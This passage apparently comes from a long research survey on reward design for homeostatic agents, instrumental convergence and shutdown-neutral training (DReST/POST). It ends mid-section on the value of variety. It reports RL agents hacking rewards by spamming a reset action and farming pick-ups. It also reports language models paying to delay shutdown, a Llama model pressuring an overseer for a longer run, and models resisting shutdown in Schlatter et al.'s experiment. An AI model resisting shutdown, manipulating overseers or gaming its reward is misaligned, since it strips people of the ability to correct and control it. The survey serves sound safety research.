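An agent that abandons the task can't be following the best plan here. Relief is the drop in drive at each step, so its undiscounted total telescopes to the starting drive minus the final drive. The final drive can't be negative, so the total is at most the starting drive, 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this cap, because it only subtracts a share of the drives along the way.

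The same is true of the reset, because it only sets the next drive to 0. Pressing it on the first step gives the full reward of 0.75. If needs then grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in small amounts over those steps, and a second press returns only that 0.03.

An agent that fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75, while one that presses the reset once and then solves the task earns about 1.55, more than twice that maximum. The shortest solutions to DoorKey took 17 steps in the median layout. With Metoyer's discount factor of 0.99, success right after one reset is worth about 0.82, and growing needs subtract at most about 0.03.

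Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it in the real environment. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best solving plan tried pressed the reset once or twice and always returned at least 1.46. Metoyer also computed the exact optimal policy in a smaller grid, and it too pressed the reset once or twice before going to the goal. Resetting added only 0.012 to its return at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

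Metoyer checked the layouts after the experiments and assumed an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. But agents with the same limited view solved the task in most runs when there was no reset, and agents with the reset could have ignored it. The failure therefore comes from the learning, not from which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Why the agents did not learn

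Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low without any skill. The trained agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum relief in DoorKey, so they had almost no more relief to gain. The steady small rewards from their presses may also have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal.

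The reset also removed the guidance that needs had provided. Picking up the key is worth 0.25 when the need to grasp is at 0.5, but only 0.01 when recent presses have kept it near 0.1. Lost guidance can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents without needs solved all 20 runs in KeyCorridor. Agents with needs and a reset solved none, so the reset must have done some active harm there.

The training records fit this account. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 runs with the reset reached the goal at least once, and half had done so within about 27,000 steps. In most runs, the agent reached the goal by accident and never learned from it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal but ended in failure, only 7 had first reached a 10 per cent success rate and then lost at least half of it.

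### Charging for each reset

Metoyer then deducted a fixed amount for every press in DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step and normalisation on.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | | 0.90 |

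With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agent returned to the task in every run. An agent that pressed 91 times in an episode would lose 9.1, far more than it could gain from relief and the task together. In the smaller grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so a designer who relied on that calculation might have chosen a penalty too low for the learner. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the learner's exact threshold is unknown.

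Penalizing the reset action requires the designer to know which action it is and to detect each use. A designer who can do that may be able to disable the action instead, and agents without the action learned faster. A penalty makes more sense when the action also has a legitimate use.

### Farming without a reset

Another failure among agents without a reset was farming. In DoorKey, some repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Farming became more common as needs grew faster. The table covers runs with normalisation on.

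| Growth per step | Steps for a neglected need to rise from 0.5 to 1 | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | 80 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 40 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 30 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 15 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last figure falls to 9 of 10 under the stricter definition that Metoyer adopted later.

Farming wasn't worthwhile either. At the fastest growth rate, the farming agents kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. The penalty from their needs was between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode. The cap held, but the agents still chose a plan far below it.

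One short repeat can be worthwhile. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, this fast growth held the return of the shortest solution to 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the lowest return on any layout to 0.97. The best plan found at that rate usually included this detour, but it still ended at the goal.

Farming also depended on the training method and the task. With normalisation off, no agent farmed for relief, whatever the size of the reward. But when agents received an uncapped, fixed reward for every pick-up, all 20 runs farmed even with normalisation off, averaging about 297 pick-ups per episode. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but every run eventually solved the task. Turning normalisation off is a poor remedy because agents trained on the task reward alone then never learned DoorKey, and the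 reset did as much damage as before.

### The predictions that failed

Metoyer grouped the registered predictions into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14 and contradicted or failed to support these nine:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| One formula combining growth, discounting and reward size predicts farming | A change that should have cut farming to at most 2 runs in 10 left it at 7 |
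| Agents paid only once per event do not farm | The scoring rule labelled all 10 as farmers, though replays showed them prolonging episodes |
| Farming takes hold before the agent finds the goal | Starting agents near the goal left 10 of 20 farming, against 9 of 20 |
| Larger relief rewards cause more farming, and normalisation removes this effect | With normalisation off, nobody farmed at any size |
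| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents first solved the task after about 312,000 steps, against 283,000 without growth |
| Normalisation makes repeated resetting more common | Every run with the reset pressed it repeatedly |
| At a charge of 0.1, agents keep resetting and fail | All 20 runs solved the task |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | It did not last in any run |
| Many agents partly learn the task and then lose it | Only 7 of 77 did |

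The fifth failure, that growth brought no gain in speed, matters most for reward stagnation because growth distinguishes these needs from a one-time bonus. Metoyer attributes the agents' success to the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which a designer had chosen by hand. When only the need to explore remained, agents solved 11 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/640 and none at 1/160. With a bonus that shrank with repeated views, as in "Paying less for each repeated state", they solved 17.

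### How far two grid tasks reach

The cap on relief is a theorem, so it holds for any task with the same reward formula and the same starting needs. The training results provide one clear case of a bounded reward with a good optimum ruining learning. That is enough to refute the idea that a bound makes a reward safe, but it doesn't show how often such rewards ruin learning.

The reset was unusually easy to find because it was always available and took only one of the seven possible actions. If it had required a particular sequence of five actions, an agent acting at random would have completed it about once in 16,807 steps, or roughly 119 times during training. Random behaviour would not have kept the needs low, and the proposed explanation for the failure would not apply. A more capable learner might still find the sequence and use it deliberately, but that would be a different kind of failure.

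Metoyer also used a single learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. One untested setting controls how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which matters because the failed agents remained almost random. Because of a programming flaw, the agents received no relief for opening doors in their first training episodes, and Metoyer can't say how much this affected learning.

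The tasks don't show whether growing needs keep an agent active indefinitely, because each episode ended when the agent succeeded, and the needs then returned to 0.5. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) similarly criticizes earlier homeostatic agents for treating balance as an episodic event instead of a continuous goal.

### Keeping needs in balance over long runs

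Pihlakas's benchmarks come closer to a continuous goal. An agent spends 400 steps on a five-by-five grid and loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high. A harder version adds a need for drink, and a comparison version rewards eating without limit. The table gives average scores on layouts that changed between episodes. DQN is a standard learning algorithm, trained here for about a million steps per trial. GPT-4o mini is a small language model from OpenAI.

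| Agent | Food without limit | Food need | Food and drink needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but did no better than random when they had to keep food within a range. The total scores don't show whether an agent starved or overate. GPT-4o mini also had only one trial per task, so its scores are weak evidence of how reliably it fails.

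*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid, so a language model only had to output how much to consume at each step. The target level was 100, and random changes lowered the level by about 1 per step on average. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. The model had access to all its earlier actions and rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku for ten trials of 100 steps each.

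Both models mostly kept a single need near its target, but with two independent needs they sometimes drove one far above its target, often after a good start. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption for the second need by 5 units at a time, from 15 on step 31 to 325 on step 99. That need's level ended 10,978 above its target. On step 99, the model earned 325 points for consuming and lost 109,840 for the excess. In another trial, it kept both needs in balance for about 40 steps and then let one drift to 227 above its target.

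This result differs from Metoyer's because the models had no reset to exploit and the growing penalties were visible to them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions or reverted to a tendency to maximise, but they tested neither explanation.

In a related post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models which start to fail in this way usually don't recover. The task itself makes recovery slow. A model at 227 above the target would need over 200 steps, twice the length of a trial, to return to the permitted range even if it consumed nothing more. Continued consumption is therefore better evidence of failure than the final level.

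The same models also had trouble when each unit added to a total earned less than the last. They could divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, with a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total from step 11 on, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Before the penalty, its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but they would have earned about 6.3 in the second total. An explicit instruction to balance the two totals improved results but didn't eliminate the failures.

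Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rate. Their tables show selected trials, but they have published the raw data from every trial, so readers can calculate the rate. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, since models fail at different steps and favour different needs. A count of failed trials would avoid that problem and show how common the failures were. Both models they tested date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which a model has to rest or find food even when this conflicts with its outside task, but reports no results.

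## What history-based goals imply for power-seeking and shutdown

An agent that settles in one room and an agent that keeps moving both usually do better if nobody switches them off. Staying on and controlling resources help with so many goals that researchers call them instrumentally convergent. Most arguments for instrumental convergence assume that an agent cares about the state of the world. Some of these arguments fail if the agent cares about whole histories instead, and designers have tried to use history-based goals to build agents that accept shutdown.

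### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. For example, a robot that does nothing but jerk its arm left and right isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. Yet it maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those movements and 0 to every other history.

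AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any agent can be described as maximising a utility function over histories, because some such function always ranks the history that occurred above all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe, including rocks.

To match the robot's behaviour, a version that adds up utility step by step must add nothing after the first departure from the robot's rule. Suppose the rule is to twitch on every step of a 100-step run, but the twitch on step 3 will knock out the robot's own plug. If each twitch adds 1, following the rule gives a total of 3. Holding still on step 3 and twitching on the other 99 steps gives 99, so an agent that maximised the total would break the rule to stay on. If the function adds nothing after the first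 departure, holding still on step 3 gives 2 and twitching gives 3, so the agent follows the rule.

An agent that wants as many twitches as possible has a reason to protect its power supply, but a robot that merely twitches does not.

### What coherence arguments leave open

According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for a swap. A trader can charge it a penny each time to swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. The agent ends up with its original apple and three fewer pennies. Such arguments support the view that a capable agent will maximise expected utility, and some people conclude from this that it will pursue goals in the world and seek power.

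Shah's robot example shows that the last step needs another premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, including whole histories. An agent that ranked the history with the circular trades above all others would lose nothing by its own standards. The theorem leads to power-seeking only if the agent cares about something like the state of the world. Shah doubts that even this restriction is enough unless the state includes only broad features of the world. A sufficiently detailed state could include a record of every earlier trade.

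Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, replies that this misses the point. Training usually grades agents on later outcomes, so it penalises strategies that lead back to where they started, as evolution did in animals. An agent could in principle have a very strong preference for circular trades, but Yudkowsky expects reinforcement learning to remove it.

One response is that this argument is about training rather than coherence. It gives a reason to think that AI systems will care about outcomes, the premise Shah said was missing. Another participant imagines a stock-market game played by teenagers who care only about making prices show funny numbers. They would pass up easy profits without making any mistake by their own standards. A critic answers that they would soon run out of play money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently.

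The practical disagreement is about how much AI training resembles that market. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence pushes agents towards goals even if it doesn't logically require them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that when it is useful to model something as maximising utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. Modelling the twitching robot this way isn't useful, because its utility function only lists its twitches and doesn't help anyone predict anything else.

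Shah still thinks developers are likely to build goal-directed agents. The twitching robot example shows a limit on what the theorem proves, but it is no reason to expect trained agents to be harmless.

### Preferences about more than the future

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, uses the same freedom to argue that a capable agent could remain open to correction. An agent with preferences only about future states chooses between two plans by comparing how the world would be after each plan ends, usually long after. An agent with other kinds of preferences can also consider what happens during the plan, including its own conduct. An agent that cares about the universe at several future dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, still has preferences only about future states.

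Researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. In Byrnes's sketch, the agent judges each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second idea covers the whole course of a plan, much as the idea of going to a football game covers both the journey and the match. A plan to remove the agent's corrigibility, or to build a successor without it, would fit the second idea badly, so Byrnes expects the agent to reject it.

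Whether the agent preserves human control depends largely on how it combines the two scores. Suppose a cooperative plan scores 60 for paperclips and 100 for human control, while a plan that disables the off switch scores 1,000 and 0. If the agent adds the scores, it prefers disabling the switch, by 1,000 to 160. It would have to weight control more than 9.4 times as heavily as paperclips to prefer the cooperative plan, and more heavily still if disabling the switch produced more paperclips. Multiplying the scores rules out plans with no human control, but a plan that scored 10,000 for paperclips and only 1 for control would still score higher than the cooperative one.

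A strict rule about actions avoids this trade-off. For example, a trading agent could get a utility of 1 for copying a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader's next move is legal, and for making no trade otherwise. No amount of profit would then justify an illegal trade. But the designer would first have to build the profit-maximising trader, which might be dangerous, and find a reliable way to tell whether a trade is legal.

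Critics of Byrnes's proposal note that earlier work on corrigibility had already used histories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, co-wrote a 2015 paper that defined utility over the complete history of a three-step scenario (an action, an observation and a second action) but found no satisfactory solution. One critic asks Byrnes to write a formula for "the humans remain in control" in even a toy world. Without such a formula, a powerful agent might find plans that fit its idea of human control but leave people with little real control.

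Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to formalise such ideas, and that the proposal was a rebuttal to the claim that this line of research must fail, not a finished plan. Byrnes has since become somewhat more sceptical of the proposal. According to the argument, an agent that cares about histories could be corrigible, but nobody has shown how to train one that stays corrigible as it becomes more capable.

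### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking compares how many possible goals favour each option. The result depends heavily on what the goals are about. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on each of three steps. On the first step, the left button shuts it down and the right one keeps it running. While the agent is running, every sequence of presses produces different observations. After shutdown, presses have no effect and the observation is always "off".

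| What utility depends on | Histories after shutdown | Histories after staying on | Share of rankings that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

The last column assumes that every ranking of the histories is equally likely. With ten further steps instead of two, only 1 in 1,025 rankings of observation histories would favour shutdown, but half of the rankings of action-observation histories still would. Turner's more general result is that most goals over observation histories favour keeping options open, while goals over full action-observation histories show no such tendency.

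Goals over states also tend to favour staying on. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 6 per step, while rooms A, B and C give 1, 3 and 5. An agent that discounts the future very little shuts itself down. Swapping the shutdown reward with any one room's reward makes that room the best place to stay. Each set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. Krakovna and Kramar use this kind of swap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), for situations an agent did not meet in training.

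In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. In practice, models generalize from familiar cases to similar new ones, so counting the reward functions that fit an agent's training is a poor way to predict what it will do.

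The same objection applies to the reassuring half of Turner's result. A utility function drawn at random over full histories ranks them without any pattern, so it mostly produces erratic behaviour, whereas training favours goals about results. A goal such as making many paperclips gives the same value to every history with the same number of paperclips, whichever buttons the agent pressed, so the even split no longer applies. The split also depends on counting button presses that do nothing after shutdown, because without them shutdown leads to only one history again.

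### Why a calendar does not make an agent safe

An agent whose goal varies by date can still have a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because it has to be running on each date to collect that date's reward. For example, suppose someone plans to switch off the agent that earns 5 in room A on odd days and 5 in room B on even days. The shutdown is set for the end of day 2, but the agent can disable the switch by giving up its reward on day 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, allowing shutdown gives it 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, while disabling the switch gives it 45.

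A goal with a final date can remove the incentive to disable the off switch if the date is early enough. If the agent counts no rewards after day 3, disabling the switch is worth about 8.6, less than the 9.5 from allowing shutdown. If it counts rewards through day 4, disabling is worth about 12.2, and the incentive returns. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a shutdown timer may have no setting that is both long enough for useful work and short enough for safety.

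Rewarding variety doesn't remove the incentive to resist shutdown either. An agent that earns a one-time reward in each of 20 rooms has a reason to stay on until it has visited them all. After that, it no longer has a reason to resist shutdown, but only because it has no reason to do anything. An agent whose goal is going to change may also act to protect its current goal, as the agent that locked the door did.

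### Paying less for a run length already chosen

Thornley and colleagues try to remove the agent's preference about when it shuts down. They call their target Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it must have no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

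No single utility function can describe such an agent. It might have no preference between a short run with one coin and a long run with two coins, or between the same short run and a long run with three coins. Yet it prefers the long run with three coins to the long run with two. A utility function would have to give all three runs equal utility to match the lack of preference in the first two comparisons, which contradicts the preference in the third. In the terms used earlier, the agent violates completeness.

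The training reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short runs in the same grid world, where it can press a button to make a run longer. In run i, collecting a coin of value c gives

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The divisor m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the reward for perfect play the same in short and long runs, apart from the discount for repetition.

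Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can. Four runs then give these rewards:

| Lengths chosen | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short, short, short | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Short, short, short, long | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 4.02 |
| Short, short, long, long | 1 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 4.11 |
| Short, long, short, long | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 4.11 |

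The agent can't tell which run it is in or remember what it chose before, so it can't follow a plan to split the runs evenly between the two lengths, which would earn the most. It earns 3.70 if it always makes the same choice and about 4.01 on average if it picks at random with equal probability before each run, which is the best it can do. Whatever length it chooses, it earns more by collecting more coins. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, an optimal agent chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

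This discount resembles the one for repeated visits to a state, except that it counts run lengths. Earlier history-based rewards required the agent to remember the past, but DReST works because the reward depends on a history the agent can't see. DReST doesn't prevent stagnation within a run, so an agent in the three-room world would still walk to C and stay there.

### From random choices to accepting shutdown

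Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that choosing run lengths at random would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because real decisions rarely fix the length of a run. Resisting shutdown makes a long run more likely than allowing it does, but a competent agent assigns some probability to both lengths whether or not it resists.

Suppose an agent wants paperclips and resisting shutdown would cost it one.

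| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at both lengths.

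Thornley supports this with the example of a customer who likes every flavour on an ice-cream wheel well enough to choose among them at random. That customer has no reason to bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. In the same way, an agent with no preference between run lengths shouldn't give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley proves that such an agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting for every run length and better for at least one.

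Thornley expects this condition to hold almost always, since resistance uses time and energy, but describes exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Having several separate ways to shut it down would reduce that risk. An agent might also treat survival after resisting as evidence of its own power. If it then expected to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 if shut down late, resisting would look better in the late-shutdown case and the proof would no longer apply. Thornley replies that surviving after a very small effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put few resources into resisting and would probably fail.

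The agent could also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley notes that exact copies would be neutral too, and that training a different kind of successor would be harder for the agent and easier for people to notice. Incomplete preferences can also expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but designers would have to train it to do so reliably.

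### Tests in grid worlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that stored a separate set of action probabilities for each situation. In the main grid, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. The best available coin was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, each over 131,072 runs.

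Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. It is 0 if the agent always chooses one length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. The DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the ordinary agents. Both groups learned to collect coins about equally quickly.

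In a real task, a designer may not know the highest possible reward for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the same length about 89 per cent of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even this agent would have no good reason to give anything up to change the odds of each length.

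In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They used the standard algorithms PPO and A2C and grouped the runs in series of 32. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
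| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on the new grids, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely, but they didn't test this. Each agent's usefulness is still measured only against the best possible result for the length it chose.

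### Tests on language models

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are larger than the models in the earlier tests but much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and offered a good or a bad result, each with a short or a long run. After training, both models split their choices on new tasks almost equally between the two good options. Neutrality rose from 0.009 to 0.998 for Qwen and from 0.709 to 0.999 for Llama.

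A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown, a choice the training prompts had not covered. In one example, a model writing a speech had a 60 per cent chance of early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of late shutdown, with a score of 9. It could change the chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but this would lower both scores by 1. The change would raise the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it. The table covers 500 such prompts.

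| Model | Average probability of paying | Prompts where paying was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after DReST | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after DReST | 22.7% | 0.0% |

DReST clearly changed choices it had not trained directly. If the models always took their likelier option, they would almost never pay to delay shutdown. But language models often sample from their probabilities, so they would sometimes pay, whereas the theory predicts that a neutral agent never does. A model that pays 29.7 per cent of the time would pay at least once in ten independent choices with a probability of about 97 per cent.

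On control prompts, Qwen tended to change the shutdown time when this improved the score for every run length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became less likely to do so even then, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the option instead of weighing its costs. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to obtain a longer run 91 per cent of the time without DReST and 47 per cent of the time with it.

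All these tests used written choices, and none involved a model working on a long task with a real opportunity to interfere with its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan tests in more realistic computer environments.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection is that longer runs are often better, and a neutral agent ignores this. He compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly compares its options within each run length and ignores their effect on the length.

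Thornley answers a similar objection about paying someone to protect a parked car. Refusing to pay is a mistake if the owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. A neutral agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Thorstad's point still holds for the designer, who may well prefer a long run.

If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while an agent that is neutral about run length chooses at random and averages 50.5. With ten possible lengths, only one of which offers a large reward, the neutral agent gets about a tenth of that reward on average. When every option leaves all lengths possible, the neutral agent no longer chooses at random, but it still won't make worthwhile sacrifices to keep running. A strictly neutral cleaning robot wouldn't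 spend a minute recharging if the only effect were to make a longer run more likely.

Neutral agents can still invest for the future. Thornley describes a choice between adding $1 to a user's account now and adding $3 later if the agent is still running. Under some further conditions, the agent gives each run length a fixed weight, regardless of how likely that length is, and adds up the weighted results. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would still invest if it had a 99 per cent chance of shutting down before the payoff, even though investing would then bring the user only 3 cents on average. Designers can choose different weights in training, but the agent wouldn't adjust them if the odds changed.

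Training an agent to be neutral in every situation might also be as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley and colleagues expect it to be easier because neutrality is a simple rule and designers can observe the length of a run directly. They have not yet compared how well neutrality and other safety properties carry over to new situations.

Thorstad also questions whether resistance to shutdown is a serious enough problem to justify these costs. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems after a warning that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less in two, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading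 models. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour. But the models date from 2025 and had little at stake, so the results are weak evidence about more capable agents with strong goals of their own.

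## Whether repetition should count for less

Most designs that get an agent out of room C make a repeat visit worth less than the first. But every visit to C is worth 5 by the designer's original measure, so the designer needs a reason to discount repeat visits. Variety may be valuable in itself, or it may only help people discover and enjoy better things, in which case it is no longer useful once the search is over.

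### Boredom after the search is over

Eliezer Yudkowsky counts boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the few human qualities whose loss would remove most of the value of the future. He does not object to all repetition, since people don't want to tire of breathing, or of changing their minds when they see new evidence. Novelty matters in activities between these extremes, where people still have something to learn. Changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a video game level new.

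Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. Any agent that learns has to explore, but an efficient one can do this without a lasting desire for novelty. A machine that wants only paperclips would put a lot of effort into research at first, do less as improvements became harder to find, and eventually repeat its best method indefinitely. Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but in Yudkowsky's view they now want novelty for its own sake. A designer who wants the future to keep offering novelty therefore has to include novelty in the agent's goal.

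A small example shows how the search ends. Suppose an agent can try as many methods as it likes, and each gives a fixed reward per step that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Trying a new method takes one step and reveals its reward. If the best known method gives m, a trial loses m − 5 on average now, and raises each later reward by (10 − m)²/20 on average. The agent stops searching once m is above the level at which

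m − 5 = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (10 − m)²/20.

| Discount factor | Stops at the first method above | Methods tried on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 9.7 | 33 |

A more patient agent searches for longer, but it still stops for good.

One critic argues that boredom is useful to any agent with a large space left to search, because it keeps the agent from sampling the same region again. On this account, Yudkowsky's paperclip machine stops searching only because it has nothing left to discover. But in the example, the machine stops with an unlimited number of methods untried. The critic's argument works better in a changing world, where searching becomes worthwhile again if good methods wear out or new kinds keep appearing.

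Yudkowsky answers that an ideal decision-maker would have a form of boredom, but that it would lead to a future people would find boring and worthless. The critic complains that he offers little argument for this. The example supports the claim that efficient exploration ends, but calculations about search can't settle whether the result is worthless, because that is a question about values.

Other readers doubt that human boredom works as Yudkowsky describes. One points out that many people are happy to win in the same way year after year, and want new things mainly as signs of status. Another knows players who enjoy playing the same racing game thousands of times. Defenders suggest that these players notice finer details or enjoy facing different friends. That may be true, but it makes Yudkowsky's claim harder to test, since almost any repetition contains some new detail.

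### Variety within one life

Carlson (2016) reports an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm of how a repeated good can lose value. Someone may value looking at a painting more than listening to a piece of music, yet value one of each more than looking at two identical paintings. If the painting is worth 10 and the music 8, the painting and music together are worth more than the two paintings whenever the second painting adds less than 8.

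In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) argues more generally that the value of a moment depends on the rest of the life around it. Suppose a 25-year-old can either live to 75 for certain or toss a coin between living to 125 and dying at once. Both options give 50 more years on average. Chappell thinks the certain 50 years are better, because a second half-century would add less than the first. But extra time doesn't always add less. Someone with one year left might value twenty more years over twenty times as much as one, if twenty were long enough to raise a family.

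Chappell also suggests, more speculatively, that duplicate experiences may count only once. If a groggy patient's moments of pain during an operation blur together completely, it may not matter to the patient whether the operation lasts two hours or four.

Cases of amnesia help separate the value of novelty from the effects of remembering. According to *Population ethics and the value of variety*, eating the same ice cream twice is plausibly worth twice as much as eating it once, even if the person forgets the first time, but this is less clear for seeing a great film twice. A musician who wrote a song, forgot it and wrote it again would seem to have wasted the second effort. A commenter adds that some goods gain from repetition. Most people would rather read two different books than one book twice, but would rather spend a second decade with the same spouse than with a new one, so a uniform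 penalty for repetition would undervalue staying with the same spouse.

### The monoculture problem

The philosopher William MacAskill extends the question from one life to whole populations in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which is a draft of a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds of the same size. In one, called Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In the other, called Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

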